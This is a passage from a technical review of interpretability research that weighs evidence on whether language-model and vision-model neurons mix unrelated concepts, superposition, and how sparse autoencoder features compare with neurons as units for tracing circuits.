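Many of the best-known neurons became known because they were unusually clear. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, of which 1% have an obvious meaning. A thorough search will find 1,000 excellent examples, but a paper that shows the best 20 would look the same if 80% of the neurons were clear. The more than 1,000 neurons that OpenAI explained well could be as few as one in 300 of those in GPT-2 XL.

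Some of the examples may also be false. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators agreed on a pattern in 14% of random sets of sentences. At that rate, they would agree on a pattern for 14,000 of 100,000 neurons even if each neuron's top texts had nothing to do with each other.

A single well-tested curve detector, even one chosen as a showpiece, proves that a neuron can have a clear function. It doesn't show how common such neurons are. Measuring that requires testing a random sample of neurons or every neuron in a layer. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen neurons pass a test, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%, however large the model is.

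Some studies count how many neurons fit a description instead of presenting only hand-picked examples. In a version of AlexNet that classified scenes, Bau and colleagues had people check a written description of every unit in the five convolutional layers against the images that activated it most. The description matched the images for 194 of the 256 units in the last of these layers (76%) and for 64% of units across all five. The test covered only each unit's strongest activations.

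*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test of 100 randomly chosen neurons in a language model designed to have few neurons active at a time. For each neuron, another model wrote a description from the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to sort ten new texts that activated the neuron from ten that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time. This was 43% better, in relative terms, than for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, which implies about 61% for the ordinary model. Guessing would give 50%. Researchers have since audited many more neurons in ordinary language models, and their results depend heavily on how they define a neuron and a concept.

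## Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Much of the field's pessimism about single neurons goes back to two examples in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues about InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. Six years later, Cammarata concluded that he and his co-authors had misread both examples.

### Cats, cars and dogs

One example is neuron 4e:55, which activated strongly on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these shared a subtle feature, but decided they didn't, because the image they had optimised for the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork.

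The other is a circuit in InceptionV1, where one neuron detects cars from windows at the top, bodywork in the middle and wheels at the bottom. This neuron feeds into several neurons in the next layer that seem to respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues thought this saved space in the network. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so later layers could distinguish them by the pattern of activity. This was more worrying than the cat-and-car neuron because the network already represented cars separately and then seemed to mix them with dogs.

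Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) surveyed language models more broadly in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They searched seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features of text, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a word completes the phrase "social security". They used sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does well, one neuron is enough to identify the feature. If it does badly but a probe with k = 5 does well, several neurons share the information.

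The middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broad features such as French. In the early layers, the neurons that responded to "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, but a few of them together clearly distinguished it from other phrases. For example, suppose three neurons respond to "social security", and each also responds to a random 1% of all other phrases. The chance that any other given phrase activates all three is one in a million.

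This is better evidence of mixing than the two vision examples because it covers many features and several models. But a probe can find only the features the researchers listed, and it doesn't show that later layers use the same combination.

### Mixing isn't the same as superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what neurons respond to, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it, though people often use "polysemantic" and "in superposition" interchangeably. Bricken and colleagues showed another explanation in their example with four contexts, where sharing a neuron lowers the training loss.

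Some calculations also require mixing. Suppose a layer has to multiply two numbers, x and y. ReLU neurons can't do this directly, but the layer can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and approximate each square with a series of straight segments. For 5 and 3, this gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Some neurons then respond to x + y and others to x − y, so a researcher who varies one number at a time will find neurons that respond to both. There are only two quantities here and as many neurons as one likes, so superposition has nothing to do with it.

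A neuron may also seem to mix unrelated concepts because the researcher doesn't know the concept that connects them. Someone who knows no thermodynamics might be puzzled by a neuron that responds both when a gas gets hotter and when two gases mix, but a physicist would recognise that entropy increases in both cases.

The cause matters because superposition is the usual reason for training a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons. If a neuron looks mixed only because researchers lack the concept it represents, such a dictionary may split that single concept into parts.

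### A V shape

Cammarata now thinks that a missing concept explains both vision examples. In his view, 4e:55 detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a 2026 report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) on the essay, lists other things that activate the neuron, including the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation. The original optimised image was misleading because the training photographs include so many cats and dogs that the optimisation picked up whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team now makes the optimisation follow the way real photographs activate the network, and also looks at what suppresses a neuron.

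The flames and water jets are good evidence for the "V shape" explanation, since they have nothing to do with cats or cars. A further test would be to draw plain Vs and vary their angle, as researchers did with curves for the curve detectors. If a V with whiskers activates the neuron much more than a plain V of the same size, then the V shape explains only part of the neuron's activation.

Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace the circuit and cut connections in it. They concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical things facing the camera, including many dogs and the front of a car. Superposition would also require some later neuron to recover "car" from the pattern, and Cammarata says none does. He says this is the only such circuit he has ever seen, and he knows of no other published one.

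This reading doesn't settle how later layers use the front-view neurons. In Leiphone's account, the car signal continues through these neurons into later circuits that recognise cars, so later layers get some information about cars from them. Those layers might use each neuron as separate evidence of a front view, or the whole set as a code for "car". Activating a different set of front-view neurons just as strongly would test this. If the later car neurons respond equally well, the original set is not a code for "car".

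### Neurons that grow branches

Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one pattern and then, during training, comes to detect related ones too, like the neuron that went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". Leiphone illustrates this with a neuron that first detects yellow rapeseed flowers, then other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would think the network had combined them at random.

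This idea and superposition lead to different predictions. If a network groups concepts only because they don't interfere with each other, a neuron's next concept could be almost anything. If neurons grow branches, each new concept should resemble something the neuron already detects, and copies of the network saved during training should show the links. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw them begin to detect related concepts. A sceptic might want a control, because a long enough chain can connect any two concepts. For example, judges could look for equally short chains between concepts from two different neurons.

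Rapeseed and broccoli are still separate concepts, even if the neuron's history is well documented. In the trained network, later layers can't distinguish between the two from this neuron's activation alone. Recursive generalization may explain why a neuron is mixed and make it easier to describe, but anyone interpreting the neuron's activation still has to account for the mixture.

### Smaller networks, broader neurons

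Cammarata also blames the design of the original InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Using the same data and model size, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

He then trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. In the smaller networks, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. If superposition were the explanation, we would expect the smaller networks to combine cars with something unrelated.

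In a more extreme experiment, Cammarata shrank one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Leiphone reports that all ten had a clear meaning. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at particular angles. This result probably doesn't refute Elhage and colleagues' superposition theory, because the theory predicts that concepts share neurons only when they are rarely present, and nearly every photograph contains curves. The whole networks of different sizes are a better test, because they can be checked for rare concepts, such as a specific kind of car.

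These results are good evidence that image classifiers don't have to become unreadable in their late layers. Language models have much more to represent, so the same claim about them needs separate evidence.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many also have related minor uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues found good descriptions for only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

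It is tempting to conclude that neurons became about fifty times as readable in three years, but the two figures measure different things:

| | 1.7% (2023) | 90% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Whole neuron | One pole |
| Who judges | GPT-4, in a fixed procedure | Newer tools, including AI agents |
| What counts as success | A description accounts for over half of the variance in activation | The pole has one main job, and small related offshoots are allowed |

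The 2023 requirement is stricter than it sounds, because accounting for half of the variance takes a correlation of about 0.71 between predicted and real activations. The descriptions that Choi and colleagues generated automatically for Llama had an average correlation of 0.61, which corresponds to about 37% of the variance. A typical description would therefore fail the 2023 test, although it scored higher than a human expert's.

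Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons. If 90% of poles had one main job, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two jobs could be unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough. It depends on the layer, on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. He would have happily left the number out, but early reviewers felt "unanchored" without one. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of cases with strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron responds to one thing, because a neuron that responds to both rapeseed and broccoli could also be a non-arbitrary mixture.

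### First reactions

Critics responded to the essay before Cammarata's team had published any technical results. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarises the reactions that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and didn't think it made the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gave the public an unrealistic impression of a field that understands very little of how the best models work.

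Potts's criticism was fair for the language-model claims in October, since they relied on a preliminary audit and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. It is less fair to the work on InceptionV1, which included new training runs and experiments. Nanda's reaction may partly reflect a change of goals. His team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, and someone who no longer aims to list all of a model's parts has less reason to care whether the parts are neurons. Hilton's objection is about how much of a model anyone can explain, not whether its neurons mix concepts.

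Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far and that the findings are not a full solution. He also acknowledged that it's an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. This concession is significant because the case for learned features depends on combinations.

### Counting a neuron's jobs

The technical paper followed in November. In it, Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This type of model divides each MLP layer into many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

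They first tested how much the weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would be an increase of 0.058, which would lower the typical probability it gives to the correct next token by about 6%. They also report that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activation is in its top or bottom 3%. If so, an explanation of only the strong activations still covers most of what the neurons do on ordinary text.

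A neuron that is rarely active could still respond to two unrelated concepts. To test for this, Tigges and colleagues traced the circuits around each neuron, meaning the earlier neurons that drive its activation and the later ones that use its output, and grouped similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for an overwhelming share of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", so this may be a branch of the kind Cammarata describes, or it may be a real mixture. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

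Modes are a better basis for counting a neuron's functions than the similarity of its top texts, because they depend on how the model uses the neuron. But combinations of neurons are still needed. If a neuron can represent either Colorado or a tornado, later layers need another signal to distinguish the two, such as a neuron that responds to weather. The model then represents "tornado" by a pattern over at least two neurons, as supporters of learned features would expect.

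Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as a baseline. This comparison matters more than the number of modes itself, because Szegedy and colleagues found that the top examples for random directions look meaningful too. A neuron with one mode is evidence that neurons are special only if most random directions have more than one.

Their tests of neuron descriptions are less informative about mixing. A judge given a neuron's description could tell texts that activate the neuron from random ones 95% of the time, but a description that combines unrelated concepts, such as "mentions Colorado or tornadoes", would also pass this test. The result is also little evidence that the judge could reliably find rare activations in a large body of text. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both active and inactive passages.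 In 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 others.

Simulated activations repaired 73% of the restorable damage from removing a neuron, a more impressive result because the model itself had to use those activations. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons most strongly, but neither this test nor the simulation covers weaker activations.

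### Help from the router

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), points out that Tigges and colleagues did not touch the model's shared expert, which processes every token, when they removed weak activations. When the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

The group also suggests that the router may be part of the reason neurons look clean. A neuron that would respond to both Python code and French poetry will look like a pure code detector if the router sends its expert nothing but code. inneratom-ai found that neurons in experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, they replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run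 this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

The selectivity is still real, since the router is part of the model and the neuron receives only code. But results from experts may not extend to ordinary MLP layers. Cammarata's impression is that mixture-of-experts and dense models are about equally readable.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

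One can also study a neuron mainly by what it contributes, rather than by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, which ranks the words that a vector in the residual stream tends to promote. They apply it to each neuron's output vector w, or to −w for the negative pole.

They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By this standard, the "John" neuron doesn't mix unrelated concepts.

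This change of perspective is useful because later layers receive the neuron's output, not the text that activated it. But "at once" makes the test easy to pass. A neuron passes even if it adds one concept through its positive pole in some contexts and an unrelated one through its negative pole in others. The 1% is also a share of sampled cases, not the share of neurons that ever mix concepts. And the Jacobian lens misses most of a model's state, so an output vector could carry a second concept that the lens can't translate into words.

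Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing throughout the model. If the meaning of a direction changed from layer to layer, the same output could represent one concept in the next layer and another in a later layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which fits the older objection that facts are too spread out to study neuron by neuron. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. So several interpretable neurons can contribute to a fact even if no single neuron represents it.

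### Weak activations

Nearly all of the encouraging results from 2026 concern strong activations, which makes them hard to use as evidence against superposition. Many neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks also looked clean at their strongest activations and showed mixing only at weaker ones. Both theories would therefore often predict a neuron with clean top examples.

Cammarata has looked at some weak activations and found that most were for related concepts. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. The audit tool also reported some unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, but in these cases the next word was often "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

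Supporters of superposition have a harder time explaining the result of removing weak activations. If weak activations carried important concepts, removing 92.2% of them should raise the loss by more than 2.9%. But the loss is averaged over ordinary text, and an average can hide serious damage to something rare, as Zhou and colleagues found when they removed a waterfall detector. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, in which the gate and input products are both negative. These are usually small, as in the "again" neuron, so at least some weak activations seem to matter.

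The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Tigges and colleagues used and lists kinds of text that might give different results: patterns the model must learn from the prompt, random words, strange tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. Neurons that look clean on web pages may not look clean on these, just as Bolukbasi and colleagues' neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of text.

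### What counts as one concept?

Cammarata doesn't think it matters much whether closely related idioms in two languages, for example, count as one concept or two. But such choices greatly affect the percentage of neurons reported as mixed. An auditor who counts "ships, voyages and steam engines" as one concept will report far fewer mixed neurons than one who counts them as three.

Tigges and colleagues cite the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who argued in 1985 that similarity alone can't explain why a category makes sense. Children, photo albums and jewellery seem unrelated until one learns that they are all things to save from a burning house. In the same way, a neuron's texts may look unrelated until one knows what the neuron does in the model. This is a good reason to study circuits before calling a neuron mixed.

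It also makes the claim harder to disprove, because a clever enough judge can find a purpose that unites almost anything. Researchers could measure this by building fake neurons, each with top texts from two real neurons chosen at random, and mixing them in with real ones. A score of 90% for real neurons would be much less impressive if judges said that 40% of the fakes had one main job than if they said so of 2%.

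### Compression in the stream, not in the neurons

Both sides may be right about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that well-trained models near the limit of their capacity have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons.

Part of the argument is that the residual stream needs compression much more than an MLP layer does, because each neuron in an MLP layer has its own axis. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, or 112 neurons per coordinate. Even if each neuron wrote exactly one concept, the neurons couldn't all write in perpendicular directions.

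Linsefors also thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other concepts are present at the same strength, they add noise of roughly 10/64, or 16% of the signal. A neuron that responds only above a threshold can filter this out. If the neurons were in superposition too, they would add more errors, and Linsefors doubts that correcting those would be worthwhile.

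A toy network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons is now weaker evidence for computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in its training task, and the advantage disappears without this mixing. But Elhage and colleagues' network, which computed 100 absolute values with 40 neurons, still shows that neurons can do useful computation in superposition when inputs are rare enough.

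Linsefors's last reason comes from a method called VPD, which looks for the parts of a network in its weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), who include Linsefors, applied it to a language model and found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If VPD found all the parts, superposition was unnecessary there. The model's neurons could still mix concepts, because a layer with fewer concepts than neurons can spread each concept over several neurons, as in the 45-degree turn.

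The early layers are probably the hardest case for Linsefors and Cammarata, because Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found neurons there that each responded to "social security" and many other phrases. To explain these neurons without superposition, someone would have to find what the phrases have in common, or show that later layers don't use the combination of neurons that picks out "social security".

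## Neurons and learned features compared as units of computation

Learned features may not describe a network's computation any better than neurons do, even if some neurons mix concepts, as those for "social security" seem to. An autoencoder is a second model with its own training objective, so its features could reflect that objective more than the network's computation. Researchers have found several reasons to worry about this, and defenders of learned features have answered most of them, with varying success.

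### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation is never exact. When researchers test a reconstruction by putting it into the model, they often report

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "loss with zeros" is the model's loss when all the activations at that point are zero. Suppose the normal loss is 2, zeros raise it to 12, and the reconstruction gives 2.3. The loss recovered is 97%, which sounds excellent. But a rise of 0.3 in the loss lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 26%.

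Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested judging an autoencoder by how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts as badly as the model with the autoencoder inserted. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer made a language model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit needs autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Much of a large model's training compute goes into the last small reductions in loss, so an autoencoder with a high score could still miss a lot of what the model learned from that compute.

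In replies to Bushnaq, Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed that the usual score gives misleadingly big numbers, but said that, besides reconstruction, it matters whether people can explain exactly when each feature activates. Neel Nanda thought the conversion to compute was hard to do properly, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

Neurons have no reconstruction error, because their scaled output vectors add up exactly to the layer's output. A neuron-level explanation can still be wrong, but only if someone has misdescribed or omitted some neurons.

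### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they also contain different features. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64 in one dictionary and three in a larger one, an effect called feature splitting. A critic would say that if the number of base64 features depends on a setting the researcher chose, it isn't a fact about the model. A defender would reply that both descriptions can be accurate, just as a map can accurately show a city as one dot or as twenty districts. Someone tracing a computation would still need to know whether later layers use the single feature or the three narrower ones.

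Feature absorption is harder to defend. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction a and "snake" by a perpendicular direction b, both of length 1. The word "snake" then produces the activation a + b. An autoencoder could describe this in two ways:

- with the two features a and b, each at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2
- with one "snake" feature that points along a + b, for a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41

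Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty. The "starts with S" feature then stays inactive on "snake", although the model represents the first letter of "snake" just as it does for other words. The sparsity penalty has therefore created an exception that is not in the model. A researcher would have no reason to suspect this, because the feature's top texts would look like those of a detector with no exceptions.

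The "snake" feature includes the direction for "starts with S", so the information is preserved. One proposed remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, so the broad features have to reconstruct the input without the narrow ones. But a single feature used as a detector will probably miss some cases.

### Two dictionaries for one model

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and the dictionary it learns depends on them. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in these starting weights. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B had only about 30% of their features in common. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

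That is a reasonable defence of autoencoders as tools, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that autoencoders find the model's own units. A more ambitious defender could keep only the features that recur across autoencoder training runs. Neurons stay the same however often someone analyses a model. But features may be more stable than neurons when the model itself is retrained, since Bricken and colleagues found that features matched better between two separately trained copies of their small model.

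### Known answers and random parts

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare a dictionary with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right dictionary size and the right number of active features.

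When all directions were equally common, one design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, even though they accounted for about 67% of the variance. One of them came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably true of real concepts, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. They found almost only the most common directions.

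This artificial problem may be harder than the real one. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/10, so 19 other directions at equal strength add noise equal to about 44% of the signal. In Linsefors's example, 100 other concepts in 4,096 dimensions add only 16%. But TopK's near-perfect result in the even case shows that the task was possible. The experiment is good evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features.

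Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them. If the usual tests measured whether an autoencoder had found the model's features, these versions should have done much worse:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
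| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of these "partly random" versions were trained more than the name suggests. In one, each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. These features could still learn a great deal, because the limit allows an overlap of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting point, whereas two random directions in this model overlap by only about 0.02. Even so, if the tests were good at recognising the right directions, letting the directions move freely should have helped more than it did.

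### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead of the autoencoder. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained autoencoders on both the original and randomised models and had a language model describe 100 features from each. Then they tested whether the language model could use a description to tell tokens that activated the feature from tokens that didn't.

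In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the random networks did so well because they still give a token such as "Paris" the same starting vector every time. Later layers scramble this vector without erasing it, so an autoencoder can find a "Paris" feature, which is easy to describe.

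Heap and colleagues give several good replies to this objection. The features differed in kind, since those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few. A random network also does a simple kind of computation, because it preserves the sparse structure of its input, and the autoencoder may describe that computation correctly. In smaller models, the trained versions scored clearly higher than the random ones, as Bricken and colleagues had found with theirs.

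This result casts more doubt on the description score than on the features. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs can't come from a single token's starting vector. But a high average score, for features or for neurons, doesn't show that they capture anything the model learned.

### One direction, four tasks

Most work with learned features also assumes that a feature's direction determines its meaning and that its activation measures how much of that meaning is present. This is part of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents high-level concepts as directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested two of the hypothesis's main ideas by training steering vectors for common language models.

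In one experiment, Hewitt found a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly it is added. Each of the four strengths steers the model towards only one task. In another experiment, two vectors each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards a third, unrelated one. So adding more of a direction doesn't always produce more of the same concept, and adding two directions doesn't always combine their concepts.

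A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose we add a direction at strength s, and two later neurons respond to it above different thresholds:

neuron 1 = ReLU(s), neuron 2 = ReLU(s − 1)

effect on task A = neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2

effect on task B = neuron 2

Ordinary neurons can give one direction two meanings, depending on its strength. For example, the direction can have an effect of 1 on A and 0 on B at strength 1, and an effect of 0 on A and 1 on B at strength 2.

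Critics could object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because an optimiser searched for them and the model may never produce anything like them. Hewitt sees no reason to call the vectors from autoencoders more natural, and challenges critics to define "natural" in a way that rules out these counterexamples. A first test could be to check whether the model's own activations ever move that far along the direction on ordinary text. If they don't, the vectors show what someone can make the model do, but not how it normally represents sentiment. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

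The result matters most for experiments that push a feature far outside its usual range, such as when Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate feature at ten times its normal maximum. It also applies to neurons, because a neuron's output vector is a direction too.

### Choosing the right verb

The objections so far concern learned features on their own. Arora and colleagues compared features with neurons directly, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They used a benchmark with four kinds of sentence:

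| Beginning of the sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Arora and colleagues found a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B for each kind of unit, using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb and kept the top ones. They then tested each circuit on 40 new pairs.

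One of their two measures was faithfulness, which compares the score of the circuit alone with that of the full model. The other has the confusing name of completeness:

completeness = (score with the circuit ablated − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0, and the model without the circuit 1.2, completeness is 0.3. Lower is better, because a high value means that units outside the circuit can still produce the right verb. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

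Earlier researchers had found that neurons did badly on this task. But *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a neuron as any direction aligned with the coordinate axes, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it, so the coordinates of an MLP layer's summed output count as neurons. Arora and colleagues used that paper's benchmark and code. When they replaced these coordinates with the activations before the sum, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

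The likely reason is that each neuron writes to nearly all the coordinates. Suppose only one neuron matters and its output vector is spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream. A circuit made of neurons then needs one unit, while a circuit made of 100 coordinates would keep only 2.4% of the vector's squared length. The coordinates of the summed output aren't a privileged basis, so using them as the baseline made neurons look much worse than they are.

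### Giving credit to the right neuron

Arora and colleagues closed the small remaining gap between neurons and learned features by changing how they ranked the units. The standard method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value in one sentence of the pair to its value in the other. It then multiplies the average slope of the verb score across these steps by the total change in activation. This requires a separate calculation for each step and can be noisy in deep models.

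The replacement, RelP, treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed for the sentence at hand and divides credit equally wherever the model multiplies two numbers. Take a gated neuron with a gate product of 3, an input product of 2 and an activation of about 5.7. Multiplying each product by its ordinary slope gives the gate 6.5 units of credit and the input 5.7, for a total of 12.2, more than twice the activation. RelP treats the curve in the gate as a fixed factor of 0.95 and gives each side half of 0.95 × 3 × 2, or about 2.9, so the total matches the activation of 5.7. The same rule applies at every layer, so the total credit doesn't grow as it passes back through the model.

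When Arora and colleagues chose neurons with RelP, about 200 were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, on par with the learned features. They used RelP only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits in the unmodified model. They got similar results when they looked for circuits without paired sentences.

This is the best direct evidence that neurons can be as compact a unit as learned features. It has some limits:

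- The sentences come from simple templates, and agreement in number is one of the easiest things a language model does.
- The main comparison used dictionaries eight times as wide as the residual stream, so a better dictionary might do better, although tests on two Gemma models with other autoencoders supported the same conclusion.
- Two circuits of the same size may not be equally easy to understand.

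The connections are also much less compact than the neurons. When the researchers removed connections as well as neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, far more than a person could read.

A model also needs many more neurons for text in general than for one grammatical choice. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had reported. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons in total that it still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, which leaves more to explain at each token.

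Learned features wouldn't necessarily make the connections easier to read. Turner and colleagues point out that even perfect features would have to connect through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all separate. Two features that never interact on real text can therefore have a large weight between them, which they call an interference weight. The same problem should affect neurons, since their output vectors overlap in the same stream.

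### Dallas again, in neurons

Arora and colleagues also tried to reproduce the Dallas example, which Lindsey and colleagues had traced with learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 50 questions asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city, and traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B processed them.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large effect and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same sort of groups as before: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing any other group except "state" also changed the model's answer in the way the group's label suggests.

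One neuron in the "say a capital" group, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", mattered in most of the 50 questions. By changing its strength, the researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of the questions.

The descriptions came from Choi and colleagues' database, which predates this experiment, so nobody could have written them to fit the circuit. But the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, and the diagram leaves out the other 234. They also picked a suitable strength for each group. Turning groups up or down is a weaker test than replacing Texas with California, as Lindsey and colleagues did. The experiment shows that researchers can find the two reasoning steps without training a dictionary, but not that the neurons explain the answer more fully than the features did.

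### Six months after August

In a more detailed study of neurons, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway round a circle of months, as one might expect from the weekday circle.

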